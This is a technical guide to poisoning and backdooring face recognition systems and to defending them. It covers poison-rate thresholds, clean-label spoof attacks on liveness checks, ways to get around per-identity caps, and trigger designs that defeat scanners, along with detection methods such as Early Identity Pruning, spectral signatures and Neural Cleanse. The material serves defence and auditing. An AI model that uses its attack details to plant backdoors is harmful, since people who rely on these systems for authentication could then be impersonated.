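The 95% and the 2% are invented, because the published figures are averages with no indication of spread. The 150.2 was measured on the output of a backdoored detector, and the example assumes that the altered annotations are about as far off. This is plausible, since the detector learns to reproduce those annotations.

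Face size is a more serious problem. For example, a face might have eyes 80 pixels apart and 45 pixels above the nose, and mouth corners 60 pixels apart and 45 pixels below it. Rotating the landmarks by 30 degrees around the nose moves them only 24 pixels on average, so the face would pass a threshold of 82. The published shifts are larger partly because the formula, taken literally, rotates the landmarks around the corner of the image. An attacker who rotates them around the face instead moves them much less.

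Dividing the distance by the gap between the eyes corrects for face size. Comparing the tilt of the line through the eyes is even simpler, because the rotation changes the tilt by 30 degrees on a face of any size. The geometric rules don't help in this example, because after the rotation both eyes are still above the nose and both mouth corners below it.

### Measuring whether the cleaning worked

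A developer can estimate what share of errors a cleaning procedure catches by planting some in a copy of the dataset. The developer adds triggers and rotated landmarks to, say, 200 images, runs the procedure, and counts how many of those images it flags. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, 2025) also injects known errors into datasets, but uses them to train a model to find errors.

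A high catch rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because a few strong examples may be enough to teach it. The direct test is to train one detector on the deliberately poisoned copy and another on the same copy after cleaning, then compare how often the trigger works on each. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a test of this kind on models that link images with captions, in which the most suspicious 10% of a poisoned dataset was removed and the model was retrained from scratch on the rest. The filtering was an effective defence and had little effect on normal performance. The ensemble check is a sensible precaution, but its benefit will be unknown until someone runs the equivalent test on a face detector.

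### Honest errors and hard faces

The closest available evidence comes from a search for accidental annotation errors in street scenes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) compared the pedestrian annotations in KITTI, a driving dataset, with the predictions of two detectors, and had people review the disagreements. The reviewers found hundreds of errors, but even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. If cleaning missed 66% of the altered images in the example above, 426 would remain, a poison rate of 3.4%. The attack experiments tested no poison rates between 1% and 5%, so it is unclear whether a backdoor would survive.

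Poisoned face data may be easier to catch than this suggests. The hardest errors to find in KITTI were people the annotators had overlooked, because a reviewer has to search the whole image for them. Fake faces and rotated landmarks are incorrect annotations, so a reviewer only has to check the existing annotations to find them. An attacker who deletes annotations to teach a detector to miss faces would be harder to catch.

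Reviewing the flagged faces is practical. In the KITTI study, eleven people took about 38 seconds in total to answer one yes-or-no question about a box, compared with 44 seconds to draw a box. At 38 seconds each, 858 flagged faces would take about nine hours of work to review.

Many of the flags will be false alarms from small or blurred faces. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four large datasets and found 22,710 missing boxes in KITTI. Only 961 of these were for objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed. They also found that methods that detect artificial errors well struggle with real ones. Testing a check on planted errors may therefore make it look better than it is, though a poisoner's alterations are artificial too.

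Deleting every image that produces a disagreement would remove the small, turned and half-hidden faces that an unconstrained system most needs to learn from. WIDER-Face labels each face for blur, occlusion, unusual pose and poor lighting, so a developer can set looser thresholds for difficult faces. The developer still needs to spot-check some of these faces, because otherwise an attacker could escape detection by marking the poisoned ones as blurred.

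Reviewers should mark the eyes and mouth themselves before seeing the supplied landmarks. The 2026 study found that annotators tended to confirm a label they were shown, though this tendency was clear in some datasets and barely present in others.

### Poison that the comparison misses

The comparison fails if the reference detectors learned from the same poisoned data, because they will reproduce its false annotations. This is a real risk with popular datasets. For example, MTCNN's developers trained it partly on WIDER-Face, the dataset it would be checking. However, a detector trained on the original release is still a good reference for a copy that someone altered later.

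The comparison also fails against clean-label attacks, in which the annotations are correct. Le Roux and colleagues cite one on general object detectors, though both of their own attacks need false annotations. Against clean-label attacks, the developer has to rely on the data's provenance and on scanning the finished detector for a backdoor.

### Relabelled spoofs in liveness data

An attacker can poison a liveness check simply by adding a trigger to photographs of spoofs and changing their labels to "live". In *SoK*, Le Roux and colleagues did this to two networks with four triggers, and the altered images made up 10% of the training data. For every trigger, the networks accepted 99.9% to 100% of the spoofs that carried it when tested in isolation. The experiments do not show how few altered images would have been enough, so it is unclear how thorough the cleaning has to be.

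A spoof relabelled "live" is still a picture of a printout, a screen or a mask, so a second liveness model has a fair chance of recognising it. The developer trains that model on data from another source, runs it on every image labelled "live", and sends the images it classifies as spoofs to human reviewers. The reviewers should not see the label, and they should see the full frame rather than a tight crop, because the edge of a phone or a sheet of paper reveals a spoof.

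The second model must not learn from the suspect dataset. A common way to find accidental label errors is to divide a dataset into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to check the labels in the part left out. With poisoned data, every part is likely to contain examples that pair the trigger with the false label. The model learns this association from the other parts and predicts the same false labels, so the check misses them.

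The disadvantage of using different data is that liveness models often do badly on unfamiliar spoofs. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, a model trained on printed photos and tested on screens had an average error rate of 12.7%, even without poisoning. Suppose that a second model misclassifies 13% of live images and 13% of spoofs, and that 5,000 of 100,000 images labelled "live" are really spoofs. It would flag 4,350 spoofs and 12,350 live images, and miss the other 650 spoofs. Reviewers would have to look at 16,700 images, about a quarter of which are spoofs.

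Some of the label errors will be honest mistakes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Face Anti-Spoofing with Dual Probabilistic Modeling*, found wrong labels, ambiguous labels and images too poor to use in common liveness datasets. They describe the problem as severe in CelebA-Spoof, the dataset that Le Roux and colleagues used. A single mislabelled spoof is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but several hundred that all have the same glasses or the same patch in a corner are strong evidence. Reviewers should compare the confirmed errors with each other before correcting them.

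### Spoof features hidden in live photographs

In September 2025, researchers at Tohoku University published an attack designed to get past a human reviewer. The attacker chooses one spoof image as the trigger, such as a face on a phone screen, and uses a neural network to hide its features in photographs of live people. The network is trained so that each altered photograph looks like the original, but a face recognition network matches it more closely to the face in the spoof image than to the person shown. The attacker then replaces some of the live images in the training set with these photographs. The label "live" still looks correct, and the number of images in each class does not change.

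The researchers tested the attack on two liveness models, STDN and PatchNet, using two public video datasets. The trigger image always came from the dataset that the model had not trained on. These were the main results:

| Dataset | Liveness model | Share of images replaced | Average error before | Average error after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW (printed photos in training, screens in testing) | STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
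| SiW (changes of pose and expression) | PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU (unfamiliar cameras) | PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43.3% |

Visual review is a weak defence against this. Two older methods of altering the photographs left visible stripes, but the new one left only minute differences around the eyes and mouth. The researchers based this comparison on example images and a numerical measure of visual similarity. An inspector would probably miss the changes, but this is unproven because the researchers did not report a trial with human reviewers.

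The attack has large practical weaknesses. It replaced at least half of the images, so the attacker would almost have to be the supplier or control the stored dataset. Comparing hashes with an untouched copy would expose the change immediately, and combining data from several suppliers limits the share that any one of them can alter. The backdoor also lets through a specific kind of spoof, whereas trigger glasses work for anyone who wears them.

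Another check is possible because the hidden features make the altered photographs resemble the wrong person to a face recognition network. A developer could run a clean feature extractor over the live images and look for people who no longer match their other pictures. If many of them match the same stranger, someone has probably tampered with the images. The researchers tested no defences, and the hidden features may affect a different extractor less than the one the attacker used.

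A clean-label attack on video is harder to screen for. In *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) changed a video's average colour over time, in a way designed to be hard for people to see. They put this trigger in the training videos that were hardest for the network to classify, which pushed the network to rely on the trigger. Plotting each video's average colour frame by frame might reveal this trigger, but the attacker can choose another.

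### A second sensor

Adding a liveness test that does not depend on the same training data can also limit the damage. A photograph or a phone screen is flat, and a depth sensor can measure that. A simple rule, such as requiring the nose to be closer to the camera than the cheeks by some minimum distance, has no training data to poison. Near-infrared cameras also help, because a phone screen gives off little near-infrared light and the face on it largely disappears.

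This recommendation rests on reasoning rather than measurement. The Tohoku experiments used ordinary colour video, and Le Roux and colleagues ran their physical tests with a standard webcam, so neither study measured how well a backdoor works against a second sensor. The protection can only work if users have to pass both tests, because if either one is enough, a backdoored colour check can still let an attacker through. Requiring both also rejects more live users: if each test wrongly rejects 4% of them, independently of the other, together they reject 7.8%.

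The two decisions should also stay separate. A single network that takes both colour and depth learns from one combined dataset, and relabelled spoofs there could teach it to ignore depth whenever the trigger appears.

A depth check would stop a printed pattern that a backdoored detector mistakes for a face, because the paper is flat. It would be much less effective against a three-dimensional mask, and it would not stop a live person wearing a trigger for the feature extractor, because that person would pass any liveness check without a backdoor.

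## Training the feature extractor so that a trigger is not learned

A live person wearing a trigger for the feature extractor will pass any liveness check, so the developer has to stop the extractor from learning the trigger. One approach is to limit how often the network is trained on images containing the trigger. Another is to watch for identities that the network learns suspiciously fast. Older methods inspect how a trained network responds to its own training images.

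### How many poisoned images a backdoor needs

Le Roux and colleagues put a patch trigger on some of MobileFaceNet's training images, relabelled them all as one target identity, and lowered the poison rate in steps. They then tested the resulting All-to-One backdoors on seven sets of faces. The network trained on batches of 1,024 images, a batch being the group of images it processes before each adjustment of its weights. MS1MV2 has 5,822,653 images, so the poison rates convert as follows:

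| Poison rate | Poisoned images in MS1MV2 | Average per batch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 291,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 5 | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.51 | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.10 | 0.4% to 4.2% |

The researchers explain the collapse as forgetting, in which the network loses what it had begun to learn about the trigger if too many batches pass without a poisoned image. They say the backdoor collapses below one poisoned image per batch, but by their own figures the limit is lower. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005, the backdoor still worked almost perfectly, although about 60% of randomly drawn batches contain no poisoned image. At 0.0001, where it collapsed, about 90% contain none. The limit therefore lies somewhere between one poisoned image every two batches and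 one every ten.

If forgetting is the cause, the limit depends on the batch size. With batches of 4,096 images, a poison rate of 0.0001 would put 0.41 poisoned images in the average batch, close to the 0.51 that was enough here. So 580 poisoned images may not be harmless when a developer trains with large batches.

Caution is also warranted because the experiment covered only one network and one patch trigger. It started from clean extractors that were already trained, and an extractor trained on poisoned data from the first batch may behave differently. The closed-set attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded at a slightly lower poisoning rate than the one that failed here.

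### Capping the number of images per person

Based on these results, Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on a large dataset with many identities and capping the number of images per identity. The cap limits how many images an attacker can relabel as one person.

The highest possible poison rate under one label is *c*/*N*, where *c* is the cap and *N* is the number of images left after applying it. Suppose a developer caps MS1MV2 at 100 images per person and 5 million images remain. (The 5 million is a guess, but the average is only 68 images per person, so the cap need not remove many.) The highest rate is then 100/5,000,000, or 0.00002. That is a fifth of the rate that failed, and a poisoned image would appear about once every 49 batches. To reach the rate that worked, the attacker would need 2,500 images under one name, 25 times the cap.

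The number of identities matters because a cap on images per person also shrinks the dataset. With *K* people and a cap of *c* images each, at most *cK* images remain, so anyone who reaches the cap makes up at least 1/*K* of the data, no matter how low the cap is. Reducing that share to 0.01% therefore requires at least 10,000 people. MS1MV2 has 85,742, but VGG Face has only about 2,600, and halving everyone's images would still leave each person's share at about 0.04%. That is between the highest rate at which the attack failed and the lowest at which it worked, so a cap on VGG Face would not ensure that the attack fails.

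The developer should inspect the identities with the most images before removing any of those images. A name with 2,900 images stands out in a dataset that averages 68 per identity. Some celebrities will legitimately have that many, so the developer can use an extractor trained on other data to check whether the faces belong to the same person. The faces under a poisoned label would belong to many different people.

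All of this is inference from the poison-rate experiment. The researchers did not train a network on capped data and then attack it.

### Two ways around a cap

An attacker can spread the poisoned images over several identities. In the example above, 25 identities with 100 images each would bring the total back to 2,500. The backdoor might still form, depending on whether the images need to share a label.

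Some evidence on this comes from an attack by Le Roux and colleagues. They put the trigger on random images and shuffled those images' labels among the identities, to make trigger-wearers match people who had enrolled normally. The attack failed to do that, but when they tested the extractors in isolation, some matched trigger-wearers with each other up to 100% of the time, which is an All-to-One backdoor.

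The effect mostly disappeared for patch triggers once the extractor was part of a full system. MobileFaceNet matched different people wearing the patch 97.8% of the time after ordinary poisoning with one label, and 2.4% of the time after poisoning with shuffled labels. A clean MobileFaceNet matched people wearing a similar patch 2.9% of the time, so the shuffled poisoning had no effect. On three other extractors, the match rate after shuffled poisoning was at most about one percentage point higher than with a similar patch on a clean network. A GhostFaceNet copy instead matched any two faces, with or without a trigger, which its operator would quickly notice.

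Two other triggers seem to have survived shuffling, but their high match rates are poor evidence that poisoning worked. A mask pattern produced matches 61.4% of the time, and a faint wave over the whole face did so 55.7% of the time. But even a clean MobileFaceNet matched strangers carrying a similar wave 89.6% of the time, and strangers wearing FIBA, a mask of the same shape, 97.1% of the time.

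Shuffling labels across a whole dataset also differs from using 25 chosen names. With 25 names, training would pull every triggered face towards 25 centres at once. The trigger doesn't indicate which centre is correct, so the network might well learn to map all triggered faces to one position among them, which would be enough for an All-to-One attack. This is untested, but a developer should not assume that the cap forces an attacker to implant the backdoor one name at a time.

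Clean-label poisoning avoids the cap because the attacker alters a person's existing images. These attacks used a poison rate of 0.3, which must mean 30% of the target person's images, since no single person accounts for 30% of the dataset. For an average person in MS1MV2, that is about 20 images, or 0.0003% of the data, and a cap of 100 would not affect them.

The noise patch failed under these conditions on all five extractors, with success rates between 0.1% and 13.7%. The mask succeeded 100% of the time on MobileFaceNet, and the wave 25% to 62%, depending on the test set. Similar patterns also work on a clean extractor, so it is unclear how much the 20 or so poisoned images contributed, and limits on the training data will not stop a pattern that works without poisoning.

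### Early Identity Pruning

Le Roux and colleagues also propose a defence that works during training. They noticed that when an extractor trains from scratch, its accuracy on the poisoned identity usually rises faster than its accuracy on genuine people. Early Identity Pruning removes the identities that the network learns fastest:

1. Start training with the temporary classification layer in place. For each identity, keep one count of the images the network has seen and another of the images it has classified correctly.
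2. Update both counts after every batch.
3. At batch 500, divide the second count by the first to get an accuracy for each identity. Delete the identity with the highest accuracy, and all its images, from the training data.
4. Set all the counts back to zero and continue training.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 every 500 batches until ten identities are gone, then finish training as usual.

The last deletion comes at batch 5,000, before the end of the first pass through MS1MV2, which takes about 5,690 batches. The rest of training, without the poisoned images, removes the network's learned response to the trigger.

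The printed pseudocode contains an error, so implementers should follow the description instead. According to a comment, this step removes the best-predicted identity, but the line below it selects the minimum accuracy ("arg min") when it should select the maximum. Copying the pseudocode literally would delete the ten identities that the network predicts least accurately and would probably keep the poisoned one.

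With the defence, the attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000 on all five extractor architectures tested (GhostFaceNet, IR-SE-50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet), and the finished networks performed on par with clean networks trained normally. If one of the ten deleted identities is the poisoned one, the defence also deletes nine clean identities. At an average of 68 images each, that is about 610 images, or 0.01% of the dataset.

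This is the most direct evidence for any measure in this section, because the researchers planted a backdoor, applied the defence and found that the backdoor was gone. But it comes from one experiment by the people who invented the defence, and the defence could work less well elsewhere for several reasons.

One is the poison rate. The researchers suggest that the network learns triggers quickly because they are coarser than the fine detail of a face, but repetition might explain it just as well. At 5%, their standard rate for poison-label attacks on extractors, the trigger appears 51 times in every batch, whereas an average person appears about once in 84 batches. If the pruning experiment used that rate, the poisoned identity had some 291,000 images, and counting the images under each name would have exposed it. The harder case is a rate of 0.05%, where the trigger appears once every two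 batches. The backdoor still works at that rate, but the network might not learn the poisoned identity fast enough for it to be among the first ten.

The accuracy estimates are also rough. In 500 batches the network sees about six images of an average person. If someone appears only once and the network classifies that image correctly, their accuracy is 100%, and if they don't appear at all, calculating it requires dividing by zero. A developer can require a minimum number of appearances before an identity can be deleted, but the minimum has to be low if the dataset is capped. With 100 images in a dataset of 5 million, a poisoned identity would appear only about ten times between deletions.

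The researchers also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. An attacker who has spread the poison over 25 names would still have at least 15 of them after ten deletions, and a cap encourages such spreading. A developer who uses both measures should therefore delete more identities. Removing 100 would discard only about 6,800 images, or 0.12% of MS1MV2. The developer should also keep the deleted images and have someone inspect them. Dozens of different faces under one name, all with the same mark, would show that the data had been poisoned, and the developer could then use the inventory to identify the supplier.

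Finally, the method is for training from scratch. A downloaded extractor already separates faces well, so during fine-tuning it may learn genuine new people as quickly as a poisoned identity. If the downloaded weights contain a backdoor, pruning the new training data will not remove it.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two older screening methods, both published in 2018, look for poisoned images after a first round of training. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it again, and records the activations, the numbers that one of the last layers produces for each image. The methods then compare the activations of images with the same label. Genuine images got that label because of the face and poisoned ones because of the trigger, so their activations ought to differ.

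Activation clustering divides the images under each label into two groups based on their activations. If one group is much smaller than the other or clearly separate from it, the developer treats that group as poisoned.

Spectral signatures gives each image a score. If *r* is an image's list of activations, *r̄* is the average list for its label, and *v* is the direction (a vector of length 1) in which the images under that label vary most, the score is

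$$s = \bigl((r-\bar r)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The developer deletes the images with the highest scores and trains again from scratch.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations and a label has five images. Two genuine images give (0, 1), two give (0, −1), and a poisoned one gives (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the images vary most in the first activation, so *v* is (1, 0). Each genuine image scores (0 − 1)², or 1, and the poisoned image scores (5 − 1)², or 16, so the developer deletes the poisoned image.

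Now suppose four of the five images are poisoned and lie near (5, 0), and the genuine one is at (0, 0). The average moves to (4, 0), the poisoned images score 1, and the genuine image scores 16. In this form, both methods assume that poisoned images are a minority under their label.

Poison-label attacks on face data can easily break that assumption. At a poison rate of 0.0005 in MS1MV2, an average target would have 68 genuine images and about 2,900 relabelled ones, so 98% of the images under the target's name would be poisoned. The methods would tend to flag the genuine photographs. They are better suited to clean-label poisoning, where poisoning 30% of a person's images still leaves most of them clean.

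The large number of identities also makes false alarms a problem. A clustering program set to find two groups will always return two, and photos of one person with and without glasses may form two quite distinct groups. If only 1% of the people in MS1MV2 split this way, reviewers would have to examine about 860 clean identities.

### The 2021 test with physical triggers

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* reports the best-known trial of these methods on faces. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They fine-tuned three pretrained face networks to tell the ten people apart, using training data in which 25% of the photographs were poisoned.

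On one of the networks, VGG16, six of the objects worked as triggers 98% to 100% of the time. The earrings reached only 69%, because anything beyond the edge of the face had little effect on the network's output. Digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised their success rate to 99%, and moving sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. Cropping training images close to the face may therefore give an attacker fewer places to put a trigger, though it does not stop triggers on the face itself, such as glasses or stickers.

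The attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because networks trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones. Nor does the attacker need to control the whole dataset. When the researchers added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures and poisoned only images of the volunteers, the same six objects still worked as triggers 68% to 100% of the time.

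Wenger and colleagues then tried four established defences against these six triggers. Activation clustering found on average 41% to 54% of the poisoned images, depending on the object, and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned images, and deleting the images it flagged and retraining the network lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. Trigger inversion, which searches a finished model for signs of a backdoor, found no backdoor in any model for three of the six objects. STRIP, which checks incoming images, caught 11% to 41% of those with a trigger.

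The researchers attribute this to real objects resembling things in ordinary photographs. Images with and without the trigger activated many of the same neurons, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, so the methods had little basis for telling them apart.

The set-up may also help explain the failure. The researchers had 535 clean photographs and trained on 80% of them, or 428, which is about 43 per person. A poison rate of 25% then requires about 143 poisoned photographs, all under the target's name. Roughly 77% of the images with that label were therefore poisoned, so the assumption behind both screening methods did not hold. This would also help explain why activation clustering flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones. The study is good evidence that these methods can fail on faces, but it doesn't show how well they would work against a physical trigger on a minority of one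 person's images.

It is also a study of closed-set networks that choose among ten or 75 people, and it uses far more poison than an open-set extractor needs. Later work has continued on closed-set networks. *MakeupAttack* (2024) uses a style of makeup as the trigger, so there is no separate object to find. The attack was tested against spectral signatures, with 10% of the training images poisoned, and against STRIP. It withstood SentiNet, a defence that looks for small areas of an image that influence the result unusually strongly. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) proposes screening with a model that handles both images and text to look for the trigger, then adding noise to neutralise it.

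Le Roux and colleagues cite an earlier warning that no defence existed for open-set extractors, and they present Early Identity Pruning as a first experiment. They also tested a physical trigger against a complete system. They photographed a beige sticky note 20 times, pasted the pictures onto training faces, and produced a MobileFaceNet with a 100% attack success rate on digital images. Then they had ten people hold up a real note in front of a camera over two days. Different people matched about 70% of the time when both images came from the same day, but only about 20% when the images came from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The trigger also failed when a hand covered two sides of the note, or when the note was squeezed or had a large circle drawn on it. Physical triggers are a real threat to open-set systems, but this one fell well short of the near-perfect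 success rates from 2021.

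## Testing a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A buyer of a finished model usually had no control over its training and can't see the training images, so they have to look for a backdoor in the network itself. Auditors use two main methods. Weight analysis compares the network's parameters with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the network misbehave on almost any image.

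Researchers developed both methods mainly on networks that sort images into a fixed list of classes, and none of the three networks in a face recognition system quite fits that description. Much of the test evidence comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Reese and colleagues report most of its results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

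### Weight analysis

The auditor starts with a collection of similar models, about half of them backdoored, and reduces each one to a list of summary numbers. These include the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer and how widely the weights vary. Many versions of this method add singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, learns from these lists to tell the two kinds of model apart. The auditor then computes the same numbers for the suspect model and applies the classifier to them, without running the suspect model on any images.

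In TrojAI, one team's version reached an AUC of 0.99 on a set of malware detectors, but only 0.75 on a set of object detectors. Another team fed the most informative individual weights to a linear classifier. Its AUC was 0.99 on image classifiers and 0.96 on object detectors that shared one dataset and two network designs, but 0.52 on a later set of object detectors with three designs and several datasets.

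Model size also matters. A small network has little spare capacity, so learning a trigger requires large changes to its weights. In a large network doing a simple task, many weights contribute little, so the changes can be small and spread across many of them.

The neurons in a layer can be listed in any order without changing what the network does, so two networks trained from different random starting points will differ in almost all their weights, even if both are clean. Sorting each layer's weights by value before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. But sorting discards information about each weight's position, which is useful when all the models descend from one starting model. On one such group, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

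A buyer should find out whether the supplier fine-tuned a public model. If so, the auditor can subtract the public model's weights from the supplier's and examine only what the supplier changed.

Weight analysis needs no output classes, so in principle it works on all three networks in a face recognition system. The difficulty is building the set of reference models. Twenty were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, but an extractor trained on millions of faces may need more. An auditor can reduce the training required by fine-tuning copies of a clean extractor, half of them on poisoned data, but the resulting classifier may recognise only backdoors inserted by fine-tuning. The classifier also gives only a score and does not identify the trigger, so a supplier accused on this basis can reasonably ask for better evidence.

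One test takes less computation and needs no reference models. A TrojAI team found that a backdoor which sends every triggered image to one class tends to leave unusually large positive weights for that class in the last layer. The auditor adds up the weights for each class and looks for an outlier. This test doesn't work on a face extractor, because the supplier has removed the classification layer. Even with the layer restored, the test relies on the layer's inputs never being negative, and embedding values often are.

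### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the standard example of trigger inversion. It estimates how much of an image must change for the network to assign any image to a given class. A change about the size of the trigger should be enough for a backdoor's target class, while an ordinary class should require a much larger one.

For each class *t*, the program looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that minimise

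$$J_t(m,p)=\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\Bigl(f\bigl((1-m)\otimes x+m\otimes p\bigr),\,t\Bigr)+\lambda\sum_{i} m_i$$

Here *x* runs over clean images from the other classes, *f* is the network, and the loss 𝓛 is small when the network outputs *t*. The mask works as it does in data poisoning, except that each of its pixels can have any value between 0 and 1. The first term favours a pattern that works on many images. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large patterns, and λ sets the balance between the two.

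The program starts from a random mask and pattern and improves them step by step, using the network's gradients (the direction in which each pixel should change to lower the total). It records the sum of the resulting mask as the trigger size for that class, then repeats the search for the next class.

The last step of Neural Cleanse is an outlier test. Suppose a network recognises seven people and their trigger sizes, in pixels, are 62, 55, 70, 58, 66, 60 and 12. The median is 60. The distances from the median are 2, 5, 10, 2, 6, 0 and 48, and the median of those distances is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation, gives 7.4. Dividing each person's distance by 7.4 gives their anomaly index, which is 1.3 for the trigger size of 70 and 6.5 for the trigger size of 12. Neural Cleanse flags a person if their index is above 2 and their trigger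 is smaller than the median, so it flags only the last person.

The comparison between classes is also the method's weak point. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe two ways it can fail. If the attacker used very few poisoned images, the trigger may be too weak to stand out. Some classes are also easy to imitate because they have a distinctive feature, as a person with a large moustache might, so they can look like outliers in a clean network or hide the real target in a backdoored one. The authors address this by penalising patterns that resemble the class's own features, so that mostly the trigger's contribution remains. They report that this improved several detectors on standard image datasets, none of which consists of faces.

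The search's penalty on size favours small patches, so it may also miss a trigger that tints the whole picture. A TrojAI team designed GRASP, a way of training backdoors, specifically to defeat searches based on gradients. Such searches succeed partly because a typical backdoor still responds to an imperfect copy of its trigger, which lets the program approach the right pattern gradually. A backdoor trained with GRASP responds only to a close match, so imperfect copies give the search little guidance.

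### Feature extractors have no classes to search

Neural Cleanse needs a class *t* to aim for, and a deployed feature extractor outputs only an embedding. The All-to-One backdoor suggests a different aim, since it gives everyone wearing the trigger nearly the same embedding. An auditor can search for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different people similar:

$$J(m,p)=-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\bigl(e_i,e_j\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{k} m_k$$

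Here, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of the *i*-th of *n* people after the program applies the mask and pattern, and cos is the cosine similarity the system uses for matching.

DECREE, a scanner that Feng and colleagues published in 2023, works along these lines. It needs neither a classification layer nor labelled images. They tested it on more than 400 encoders (networks that turn images into embeddings) from general image recognition and reported high detection accuracy. Face extractors are harder to test because they are trained to discard everything but identity, and some patterns can give different people similar embeddings even when there is no backdoor.

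With no classes to compare, the auditor has to judge the pattern's size against the result for clean extractors of the same design. Le Roux and colleagues used two triggers on 112-by-112-pixel faces. One was a patch 15 pixels square, so its mask adds up to 225. The other was a wave that covered all 12,544 pixels at an opacity of 0.3, so its mask adds up to about 3,760. If the search needs a mask of around 3,000 (an invented figure) to make a clean extractor confuse strangers, the patch would stand out clearly, but the wave would not stand out at all.

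A supplier who still has the temporary classification layer could make the audit easier by handing it over, since the attacker's target identity is one of its columns. But the layer has one column per person, and at one minute each, searching all 85,742 people in MS1MV2 would take almost 60 days. K-Arm, a method from TrojAI, spends most of its time on the classes whose triggers are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class in full, though it was tested on networks with far fewer classes.

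In 2022, Unnervik and Marcel instead treated a backdoored face recognition network as an anomaly. Their method assumes nothing about the trigger, and they reported perfect detection on their own collection of networks, which had various triggers, positions and pairs of identities. But it requires the trained network and the clean part of its training data. A buyer seldom has that data, and a developer who knows which part is clean has already solved much of the problem.

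Results on closed-set face networks are a poor guide to open-set extractors. If an attacker poisons a small closed-set classifier and then reuses it as an extractor, it tends to make too many mistakes on ordinary faces to be deployable. An attacker targeting a real product would need a method designed for open-set recognition.

### Trying on glasses, hats and masks

Trigger inversion usually produces a smudge of coloured pixels, but an attacker at a door is more likely to wear an object. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) combine trigger inversion with a catalogue of real accessories.

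Their program first looks for a raw pattern *v* that minimises the average, over clean images *x*, of

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x+v),t\bigr)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1$$

TV is the total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ, so this term favours solid shapes over speckle. The last term adds up the absolute values of *v* and keeps the pattern small. The program then takes each accessory in the catalogue, finds the position and size at which it best matches the raw pattern, and pastes it there on a set of test faces. It ranks the accessories by how often they make the network output the target person.

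The researchers trained 50 networks, each with one of 50 accessories (sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties or fake moustaches) as its trigger. Their catalogue contained similar objects but not the triggers themselves. The method listed an accessory of the right type and colour in its top five for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that tried each object at many positions and sizes. After they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the figures fell to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was a combination of two accessories, the method listed the right pair only 20% of the time. The combinations it found still fooled the networks on 89% of images on average, so an auditor would have seen that something was wrong.

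Identifying the trigger of a network already known to be compromised is easier than deciding whether a network is compromised. Raj and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored networks and got an AUC of 0.82, but the setting they chose flagged half of the clean ones. They also report catching 94% of the backdoored networks, which is impossible with only ten. They attribute the false alarms to accidental weaknesses in the clean networks, but a buyer would still have to investigate each alarm.

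These were closed-set networks, but a simple version of the idea works without classes. The auditor takes one photograph each of 200 people, pastes the same glasses onto every face, and compares the embeddings of all 19,900 pairs. In experiments by Le Roux and colleagues, a clean copy of MobileFaceNet matched strangers wearing a patch 2.9% of the time, and a backdoored copy matched them 97.8% of the time. At those rates, a clean extractor would match about 580 pairs and a backdoored one about 19,460. The auditor should also run the test on a clean extractor for comparison. Testing fifty accessories requires 10,000 images, which is little computation for a small network. The test can find only triggers that resemble something in the catalogue.

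### A liveness check has only two classes

A liveness check has two output classes, so Neural Cleanse can search for one pattern that gets spoofs classified as live faces and another that gets live faces classified as spoofs. But its outlier test can never flag either class, because two trigger sizes are always equally far from their median. If the sizes are 60 and 12, for example, the median is 36, both sizes are 24 away from it, and the median distance is 24. Both classes then get an index of 24/(1.4826 × 24), or 0.67, as they would with any other pair of different sizes.

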